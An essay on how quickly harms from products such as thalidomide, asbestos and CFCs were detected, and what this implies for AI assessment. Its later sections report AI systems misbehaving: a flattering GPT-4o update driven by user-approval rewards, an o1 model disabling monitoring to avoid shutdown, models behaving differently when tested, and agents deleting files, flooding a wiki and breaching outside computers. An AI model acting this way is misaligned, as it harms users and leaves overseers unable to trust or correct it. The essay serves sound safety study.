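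Two studies suggest that such a system could have caught rofecoxib. Patadia and colleagues found that European health records showed a raised rate of heart attacks as early as 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British records of 3,218 patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure after starting the drug. It compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, so that lasting differences between people could not distort the result. A clear association appeared after two years of sales, compared with three years in a more conventional case-control study.

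These estimates are probably too favorable. Patadia and colleagues did not adjust for confounding, and their relative risk of 4.5 in 2000 was more than twice what the later placebo trial found. In the British study, some of the earlier periods may have come before the patient's first prescription, which would make drug use look concentrated just before the event. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for. Health records might have helped settle the argument over Merck's first trial, but only if someone had taken the result seriously.

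The FDA can use Sentinel to study a drug because insurers record who received it. Nobody keeps a comparable record of who breathed asbestos dust or exhaust, or of how long each child spends on Instagram. Even for medicines, the FDA judged Sentinel's main system inadequate for more than half of the safety concerns it considered between 2016 and 2024, mainly because insurance claims contain too little clinical detail.

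It is also unclear how much the 2007 law has sped up regulators. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The time to the first safety action, such as a new boxed warning or a withdrawal, was about 60 percent shorter for drugs approved after the law. This estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been a much greater reduction or a slight increase, so "largely unchanged" is too strong. Among the 91 drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The first safety action took about eight times as long for rare-disease drugs as for others, probably because so few patients take them.

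## How often do early warnings turn out to be false?

In two studies that followed up old warnings, between a quarter and two fifths of the warnings turned out to be false or were still unconfirmed years later. The studies cover only 78 warnings in total, so the true share could be quite different.

The histories of thalidomide, asbestos, lead and CFCs can't settle the question, because people remember and study those products for having ended badly. A list of disasters leaves out warnings that came to nothing, and products that were safe all along. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new products are harmful, and people raise an early alarm about 80 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones:

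| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No early warning | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Of the 170 products that drew a warning, 80 are harmful, so 47 percent of the warnings are true. This share can't be calculated from a collection of disasters, which come only from the 100 products in the "harmful" column, or from a regulation critic's collection of false alarms, which come only from the 90 harmless products that drew a warning.

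The share of warnings that are true depends heavily on how common real hazards are. If only 10 of the 1,000 products were harmful, equally careful observers would raise 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 7 percent of their warnings would be true. If 500 were harmful, 89 percent would be. Lucy Deane was an inspector who knew what other dusty trades did to workers, so her warning about asbestos deserved more trust than an alert from a computer scanning thousands of pairs of drugs and side effects.

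### What became of old warnings

Vandenbroucke's figure of 35 correct case reports out of 47 comes from *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982). Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, examined the first reports of suspected drug reactions that four leading journals had published in 1963. He looked for confirmation eighteen years after their publication, in textbooks, databases and the department's files.

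Of the 35 correct reports, 28 had been convincing from the start, for example because the patient collapsed immediately after taking the drug or because the reaction came back when the patient took it again. The remaining 19 of the 47 reports were doubtful when they appeared, and only 7 of them were ever confirmed. A regulator who had acted on all 19 might have been wrong nearly two thirds of the time.

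An unconfirmed warning is not always false. Eight of the 12 unconfirmed reactions were rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, which could be real but too infrequent for anyone to report again. The other four were common problems such as hair loss and miscarriage, which only a large study could link to a drug. Correct warnings can also take years to confirm. One of the seven confirmed reports linked oral contraceptives to heart attacks, and it took seven years to be confirmed and 13 to be generally accepted. If Venning had checked after five years, he would have counted it as unconfirmed.

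The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were more often true than those from a government agent or an advocacy group. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true. Mazur studied only public controversies, so his sample leaves out warnings like Deane's that hardly anyone heard.

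*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined a larger and more recent set of 603 possible side effects that the FDA had picked out of its adverse event reports from 2008 to 2019. The FDA had resolved 413 of them by December 2021 and took action on 78 percent of those, usually by changing a drug's label. This doesn't mean that 78 percent of the warnings were true. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 of the resolved warnings, and a study supported the FDA's decision in only 17 of those cases. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes that there is no generally accepted standard for telling a real drug risk from a false signal.

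### The 88 alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature for cases that someone had called an overreaction and found 88. Two of the three researchers described the study again in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. The editors of the 2001 volume had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable.

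Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it meets two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk was not there. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
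| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

For example, critics argued that fear of accidents had stopped the construction of nuclear plants in the United States for no good reason. Hansen and Tickner replied that radioactive waste and rising costs had also contributed.

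Besides saccharin, the false positives were the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, the FDA's long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn. The Department of Agriculture expected a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the harvest again, but the disease did far less damage than the year before. Only two of the four cases, saccharin and irradiated food, were false warnings about a product.

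The study shows that critics' lists were unreliable. They included secondhand smoke as a cause of lung cancer and hormone therapy as a cause of breast cancer, which are both real risks. But the 88 cases were ones that critics had chosen to complain about, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out false. The study's definition of a false positive also leaves out every false warning that regulators ignored. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but that warning doesn't count as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, even as many British parents refused it. Among only the cases classed as real or false, 4 out of 32, or one in eight, were false.

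Hansen and Tickner openly favor precaution, which could have affected how they sorted the cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as "real". He thought they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The classification of a case can also depend on who makes it. The review of Mazur's book calls the American cranberry scare of 1959, over traces of a weedkiller, a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as unresolved. They accept that other researchers would sort some cases differently, but they do not accept that this would change their main result.

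### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. As far as anyone knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine.

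The epidemic never came, but doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves. It occurred in one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and in fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to 200 to 400 cases, compared with fewer than 40 without the vaccine. The government suspended the campaign in December, less than three months after it began. The vaccine's hazard was one of the quickest in this history to be detected, because the disease was rare and appeared within weeks.

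Hansen and Tickner put the cost of the vaccination campaign at about $225 million, including compensation and legal costs. The 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the campaign would have been worth its final cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 12 percent. Given what scientists believed in the spring of 1976, the decision to vaccinate was not unreasonable.

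It may still have been the wrong choice, because there was a cheaper one. A member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. The head of the CDC and a few colleagues reportedly dismissed this during a coffee break because they thought distribution would take too long. British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor.

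### Saccharin

Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the FDA proposed to ban it. Saccharin was then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, because the agency had banned its main rival, cyclamate, a few years earlier. After protests from dieters and people with diabetes, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead.

Researchers later found that high doses of saccharin form crystals in rats' urine, which irritate the bladder until tumors develop. This doesn't seem to happen in people, and Congress dropped the warning label requirement in 2000. Rat experiments can also miss real harm, as many did with thalidomide.

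The label did limited damage because saccharin stayed on sale. Hansen and Tickner add that worries about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. They also defend the original decision, since nobody in 1977 could have known the effect was specific to rats.

### Bendectin

Bendectin, known in Britain and Australia as Debendox, was a pill for morning sickness. Its American maker, Merrell, had earlier tried to sell thalidomide in the United States. Roughly 30 million women took Bendectin between the 1950s and 1983. About 3 percent of all babies have a serious birth defect, so around 900,000 of these women would have had an affected child even if the drug were harmless. After thalidomide, some of them naturally blamed the pill.

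William McBride, who had raised the alarm about thalidomide in Sydney, became one of the best-known critics of Debendox and testified against Merrell in American lawsuits. In 1982 he published an experiment testing hyoscine, a drug that acts much like an ingredient in older Debendox tablets, on rabbits. Two junior colleagues said he had altered the data. In 1993 a medical tribunal in New South Wales found him guilty of scientific fraud and struck him off the medical register, though he regained his registration five years later.

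The evidence that cleared Bendectin was separate from McBride's fraud. Paul McKeigue and colleagues (1994) pooled 27 studies and found a relative risk of birth defects of 0.95, or practically no difference between women who took the drug and women who didn't. The fraud also doesn't weaken the case against thalidomide, which Lenz had established independently. But McBride's later career is a reason to judge a warning by its evidence, even when the person giving it has been right before.

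Merrell stopped making Bendectin in 1983, saying that lawsuits and insurance had made it too expensive to sell. The withdrawal tested whether the drug caused birth defects, as thalidomide's had. Birth defects fell after thalidomide was withdrawn, but Jeffrey Kutcher and colleagues (2003) found that the US rate did not fall after Bendectin was, while hospital admissions for severe nausea in pregnancy doubled. The FDA approved a pill with the same two active ingredients in 2013. Hansen and Tickner list the case as an "unregulated alarm" because the company, not a regulator, took the drug off the market.

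### The argument over precaution

According to the precautionary principle, governments may restrict a product that could do serious harm before anyone has proved that it does. David Gee, who edited the European Environment Agency's reports, has argued that the strength of evidence required should depend on what is at stake. The agency's *More or less precaution?* blames resistance to the principle on businesses that fear short-term costs and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting a cause. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, distinguishes pure science, where it makes sense to guard mainly against false claims, from science that affects people's welfare, where wrongly denying a danger can injure them.

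The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that restrictions are risky too. If a government must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, it can neither permit nor forbid a new drug, so a strict version of the precautionary principle rules out every option. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, writing with John Graham, similarly argues that action against one risk often creates another. *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* adds that a ban takes a product away from people for whom its benefits outweigh its dangers, as happened to women with severe morning sickness. Shamoun, Calabrese and colleagues, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argue that consumers pay part of the cost of regulation, which leaves them less to spend on protecting themselves.

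Both sides could accept the same simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *H* the harm from leaving a dangerous product on sale, and *C* the cost of restricting a safe one. Restriction is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

If the harm would be nine times the cost, the threshold is 10 percent. In the example at the start of this section, regulators should then act on a typical warning when 100 of the 1,000 products are harmful, but not when only 10 are.

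The two sides disagree mainly about the sizes of *C* and *H*. Hansen and Tickner think false alarms usually have minor consequences, partly because regulators can correct them quickly. That was true of swine flu, but saccharin carried its warning for 23 years, and American women went without Bendectin for 30. Gee's side has the stronger case where a mistake is hard to reverse, as with asbestos and CFCs, while the critics are more persuasive about medicines and vaccines, because people who lose a useful product may fall ill without it.

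Regulators can also act on a warning without imposing a ban. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds. But nitrites prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did. The Department of Agriculture therefore told producers in 1978 to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction that forms the compounds. Within a year after monitoring began, the compounds were undetectable in nearly all bacon.

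## Which lessons carry over to the assessment of AI systems?

The lessons about gathering evidence carry over best. An AI company can fail to ask the right question, ignore an odd result or keep its data to itself, much as the makers of earlier products did. One difference is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, which drugs and minerals could not do. The lessons about what happens after a warning carry over less well. A company can withdraw a model from its own computers within a day or so, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

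Most current concern is about general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on large amounts of data, and people use it for anything from writing letters to fixing code. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write.

### Suspect the useful property: the GPT-4o update

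CFCs and asbestos did harm through the same durability that made them useful. Chatbots are attractive partly because people like their answers, and in April 2025 this caused trouble for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. An update to its GPT-4o model made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

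An invented example shows how this can change a model's behavior. Suppose the software rates two answers out of 10 on the older signals and on user approval:

| Answer | Older signals | User approval | Score if approval counts for 20% | Score if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Training favors the candid answer at 20 percent and the flattering one at 40 percent. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

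The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had probably pushed the model toward flattery, so a flattering model was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and decided to trust the users' ratings, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

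OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Nearly everything known about the decision comes from the company, and its account includes no estimate of how many people the update harmed, if any.

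The useful property is more suspect in AI than in asbestos, because training keeps strengthening whatever raises the score, including side effects that nobody wanted, whereas nobody adjusted asbestos fibers to make them last longer in the lung. User approval is still worth measuring, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### Tests answer only the questions people ask

Grünenthal's tests on mice counted deaths among adult animals, so they could not reveal damage to a fetus. AI developers also test mainly for the dangers they already have in mind. In 2025, the safety tests that could stop an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) noted that the safety policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all covered weapons of mass destruction,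 cyberattacks and models acting on their own, and warned that this focus leaves out slower harms to society, such as large-scale discrimination.

A badly chosen measure can hide a harm even from developers who are looking for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. Its developers were worried about racial bias, but they used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

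Short tests also miss the effects of long use, as thalidomide's nerve damage showed. Tens of millions of people now use AI companion apps, which they talk to much as they would to a friend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that a small share of users show increased loneliness and less social contact. Lonely people may use these apps more, so researchers would have to follow users for months to find out whether the apps are the cause. By then the developer may have changed the product. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

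The comparison with drugs is weakest when it comes to deciding what to test. A company selling a sleeping pill could have predicted that pregnant women would take it, but a general-purpose model has no short list of uses. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the methods for anticipating misuse immature and reports that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

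But once someone knows what to test for, testing a model is usually much quicker than testing a drug. Somers's experiments on pregnant rabbits took about five months, while a developer can give a model thousands of prompts in a day.

### Keep the odd results

NASA's software flagged the oddly low ozone readings over Antarctica but kept them, so scientists could go back to them later. Gardner's successors left the tumors he had found in mice out of their report on asbestos. In the testing of GPT-4o, the odd result was that testers felt uneasy about the model. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

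Odd results matter because a test covers far fewer conversations than a model will have in use. If a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears in none of *n* test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance of missing a behavior that occurs once in 100,000. If 700 million people then have one conversation each in a week, the behavior will occur about 7,000 times.

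A small test can miss even a fairly common behavior. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on o1, an earlier OpenAI model. The experimenters led the model to believe that its actions were monitored and that it would be shut down if it acted on its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. An assessor who ran the experiment only 20 times would have had a 36 percent chance of never seeing this.

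A single strange answer can also be an accident of the question's wording. Assessors should therefore record it and try to reproduce it, rather than ignoring it or canceling the launch.

### Measure the baseline first

Halley Bay's record revealed the ozone loss because it began in the 1950s and so provided a baseline. Kehoe had no such baseline because he compared lead workers with coworkers who had also breathed lead. For AI, Raman and colleagues recommend judging any increase in risk against an appropriate "base case", meaning what people could do without the model.

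Suppose 25 percent of beginners complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help. If 20 percent can do it with only a search engine, the model adds 5 percentage points, but if only 2 percent can, it adds 23. The choice of baseline matters more with each new model. If each of five new models adds 4 points, and the developer compares each one only with the model before it, every comparison will show a rise of only 4 points, although the total is 20.

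Baseline data for society as a whole are poor. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that systematic data on how often this happens are limited. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, so it is too late to measure life there before AI. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share is probably still below 10 percent. This leaves researchers with people to compare AI users with, whereas those who studied lead in the United States had hardly any such comparison group. However, countries with low AI use also differ from those with high use in many other ways.

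Companies could make a better comparison themselves. They already test updates on a small group of users, and they could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for several months. Comparing the groups would show how an update affects the individuals who use it but, like the experiments on leaving social media, would miss effects that depend on what everyone else is using.

### Let outsiders see the data

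An asbestos company refused to show Selikoff its records, and he found what he needed only because a union had kept its own. Bommasani and colleagues add the example of ExxonMobil, whose researchers projected global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. In their report, which the governor of California had requested, they recommended that independent experts check AI companies' safety claims. They also recommended legal protection for those experts, because companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in March 2024.

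Outside assessors still have limited access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. When a company shares more, it can strongly influence what assessors examine and publish. Brundage and colleagues propose audits with four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Some contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and might gain from demand for audits, but this doesn't make their description of the current gaps wrong.

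AI companies have a better reason for secrecy than asbestos companies had. Someone who stole a model could misuse it, but nobody could have used records of insulation workers' deaths to hurt anyone. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see confidential material under strict conditions and publish only their conclusions. Those conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their AI systems, whereas a thalidomide tablet was the same substance from one year to the next.

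### Collect reports of harm after release

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting harm from AI, much like those for drugs, and thought existing regulators could handle some of the problems it revealed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists incident reporting among the ways of managing AI risks, but notes that most such efforts are voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

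*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the public AI Incident Database contains more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, from crashes of self-driving cars to biased hiring software. The FDA, by comparison, handles about 6 million reports a year. The number of reports depends heavily on who is asked to report and how easy reporting is, so this difference doesn't show that AI is safer than medicine.

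Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people used each system. Suppose a database has 150 reports of dangerous medical advice from one chatbot and 50 from another. If the first has 100 million users and the second has 10 million, the first has 1.5 reports per million users and the second has 5. Drug regulators often have the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host AI models could publish how many people use or download them.

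People often don't know which AI model they have used, because companies build other developers' models into their own products. Some women likewise didn't know they had taken thalidomide, because it was in combination remedies that did not name it. Warnings also have to reach everyone concerned. McBride's warning about thalidomide took more than five months to get from Sydney to the head office in London. A trick that defeats one AI model's safeguards often works on models from other companies, so Bommasani and colleagues want a system that passes such findings on to all the developers affected.

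Even a good reporting system would mostly catch distinctive harms. If a chatbot made its users slightly lonelier, few of them would report it, just as few doctors reported heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In 1980 Collingridge described a problem that regulators of any new technology face. Early on, they can easily change the technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand its effects, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", which is that laws change more slowly than technology.

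The internet is a good example of a technology that became hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues describe how its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the connected machines. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Too much already depended on the original design for anyone to replace it easily, and even more came to depend on it later.

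Collingridge's dilemma fits CFCs fairly well, because nobody knew the relevant chemistry for forty years, but it is a poor fit for leaded gasoline. Clark warned about lead in street air before the fuel went on sale, when a ban would have cost little, so unforeseeable effects were not the main problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" but puts more weight on the danger of acting too soon. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

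Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless, and he favored rules that could adapt to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) also suggests predicting early on how people might live with a technology under different rules. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know and revise their rules as they learn more. It also rejects broad restrictions based only on speculation.

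Early action is more reasonable when the rules are easy to reverse. If a regulator could correct a false alarm quickly enough to prevent nine tenths of the harm it would cause, the 10 percent threshold in the earlier example would fall to about 1 percent. But rules meant to be temporary can last, as saccharin's warning label did for 23 years.

### Recall and test detection

How hard it is to withdraw an AI model depends mainly on who holds its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's weights on its own computers, so it could replace the faulty version for everyone at once, which Grünenthal could not do with the thalidomide tablets already in people's homes. But a rollback doesn't undo what people did on the model's advice. Withdrawing a model also becomes more disruptive as businesses and users come to depend on it.

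Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall these models and that their safeguards are easier to remove. They are like CFCs that have already escaped into the air, except that a computer file doesn't slowly break down as CFCs do. People may stop using an old model when better ones appear, but someone who wants it for a harmful purpose can keep it.

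Published weights also let independent researchers examine a model closely. Two lessons from earlier hazards therefore conflict, because full access helps outsiders find problems but can make a faulty model impossible to withdraw.

None of the technologies in the earlier cases could detect that it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real conversations but never when it detects a test, and it detects 90 percent of tests. Assessors will then see misbehavior in only 1 percent of their tests. Running more tests will measure that 1 percent more precisely but won't bring it closer to the real rate of 10 percent. Assessors need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence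 from ordinary use itself.

### How far to trust comparisons with past disasters

Kroll and colleagues think the AI industry has ignored lessons that safety engineers learned from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand, but haste, poor communication or financial pressure kept them from acting. They also reject the idea that AI is so new that researchers must reinvent safety.

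The example of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner applies directly to testing. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the plane was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and the company did not tell the pilots, which led to fatal crashes. Similarly, a model that has passed its tests as a general chatbot may not be safe in a hospital.

The claim that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand rests on cases that ended badly, which is also a weakness of the European Environment Agency's collections. Bommasani and colleagues reduce this problem by including successes, such as the American rule that required seat belts in new cars from 1968. The belts have saved thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful.

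Bommasani and colleagues are also more careful about what such comparisons can prove. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They point out that a country can enforce its own building code, whereas software crosses borders, and that society has much less time to settle the rules for AI than it had for seat belts.

Ziosi and colleagues put more emphasis on what is new. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and they think some safety practices being developed for these models may undermine established ones. They still organize their work around the standard stages of risk management, so they disagree with Kroll and colleagues mainly about how much of the old approach needs to change.

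Some historical comparisons are too loose to be very useful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs six possible AI catastrophes with historical events. It compares the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer with the carbon emissions of data centers, because both harm people who had no part in the activity. The comparison is fair, but it applies equally to almost any pollution. The paper also compares a sudden AI takeover with the 1973 military coup in Chile. The coup shows that a government can quickly lose control to people with different aims, but it is little evidence about whether an AI system could or would take control.

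Kroll and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they reject questions about the risks of hypothetical future AI systems. In 1974 the danger from CFCs was also hypothetical. Molina and Rowland were right to warn people about it, even though they had only a calculation and no measured loss of ozone. Their warning deserved attention because they had set out each step by which CFCs would damage the ozone layer, so other scientists could check their reasoning. Predictions about future AI systems should meet the same standard.

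## Will harms from AI systems be detected faster or slower than earlier ones?

People will probably detect abrupt harms from AI much sooner than they detected the harms of asbestos or lead, provided that the harms leave a trace in a computer log. In 2026, companies took from a few days to several months to disclose break-ins by their own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running programs and visiting websites, with little supervision). Gradual changes in common outcomes, such as loneliness or youth unemployment, could still take many years to establish, because logs record what people typed but seldom what happened to them afterward.

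### What developers can find in their logs

Selikoff had to rely on a union's files, but an AI developer usually has a record of each conversation with its chatbot and each command its agents ran. There are too many records for people to read, so companies use AI models to read them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio to find patterns across conversations (Tamkin et al., *Clio*, 2024). A model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model names each group. Analysts see the names and sizes of the groups but not the conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. It also uncovered a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although their messages did not look suspicious individually.

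Unlike an investigator designing a case-control study, an analyst using Clio doesn't need to suspect a pattern beforehand. But to protect privacy, Clio drops any group with too few people, so a group as small as McBride's three babies would probably not have appeared.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a different approach that OpenAI has tried, which uses a model to read users' responses, detect when the chatbot did something wrong and work out what it was. Sheahan argues that some failures are "unknown unknowns", which appear only when a model is put to the full range of real uses. Her method should work well for mistakes that annoy people, but probably less well for flattery.

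Harms may also be detected faster because AI systems have more users. Suppose a product causes a severe reaction in one user per million each week. If 10,000 people use it, the first case will take about 100 weeks to appear on average. If 800 million people use it, there will be about 800 cases in the first week. Those cases could still be scattered among many doctors, as the early thalidomide births were, so someone has to collect the reports.

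Some AI failures can be detected with little need to gather reports from many users. A person whose database has vanished knows that something is wrong, and usually knows which program was running. In July 2026, several software developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, logged the complaints on 12 July (OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a summary written by AI).

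Outsiders sometimes find problems that a developer has not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had considered it similar to misbehavior it had already described, and said AI developers had no clear standard for what to report.

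### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

The best evidence on how quickly AI harms are detected comes from cases in which AI agents got into, or tried to get into, other organizations' computers. Most happened while developers or researchers were testing or training the agents.

| Target and company running the agents | Activity | Disclosure or attribution | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | 30 July: Anthropic tells the public | 91–120 days |
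| Google's case | May | September: Google confirms it | 3–5 months |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 10 September: OpenAI tells the government | 84 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July: OpenAI recognizes its own agents | 9 days |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | Late September | OpenAI tells the government | Up to 2 days |
| Epoch AI (Trajectory Labs) | 20 October | 16 November: press reports | 27 days |

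Each lag starts on the first day of the activity. When only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible lags. Some accounts date the first actions against Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to 9 July, which would make that lag 11 days.

These lags can't be compared directly with the 51-year recognition lag for asbestosis, because they measure only how long it took someone to disclose or explain a particular event, and because a break-in, unlike asbestosis, has no latency period. Even so, developers found these events within months by searching old records.

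Anthropic's case shows how quickly past incidents can be found once a search starts. Anthropic reviewed its past tests only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. The review began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review eventually covered more than 141,000 test runs. Evidence of the earliest incident had been in Anthropic's files since April, so nearly all the delay came before the review started.

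Two of the three organizations that Claude models breached during cyber tests had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third (IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*). The Australian government did not notice the Medicare breach either. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

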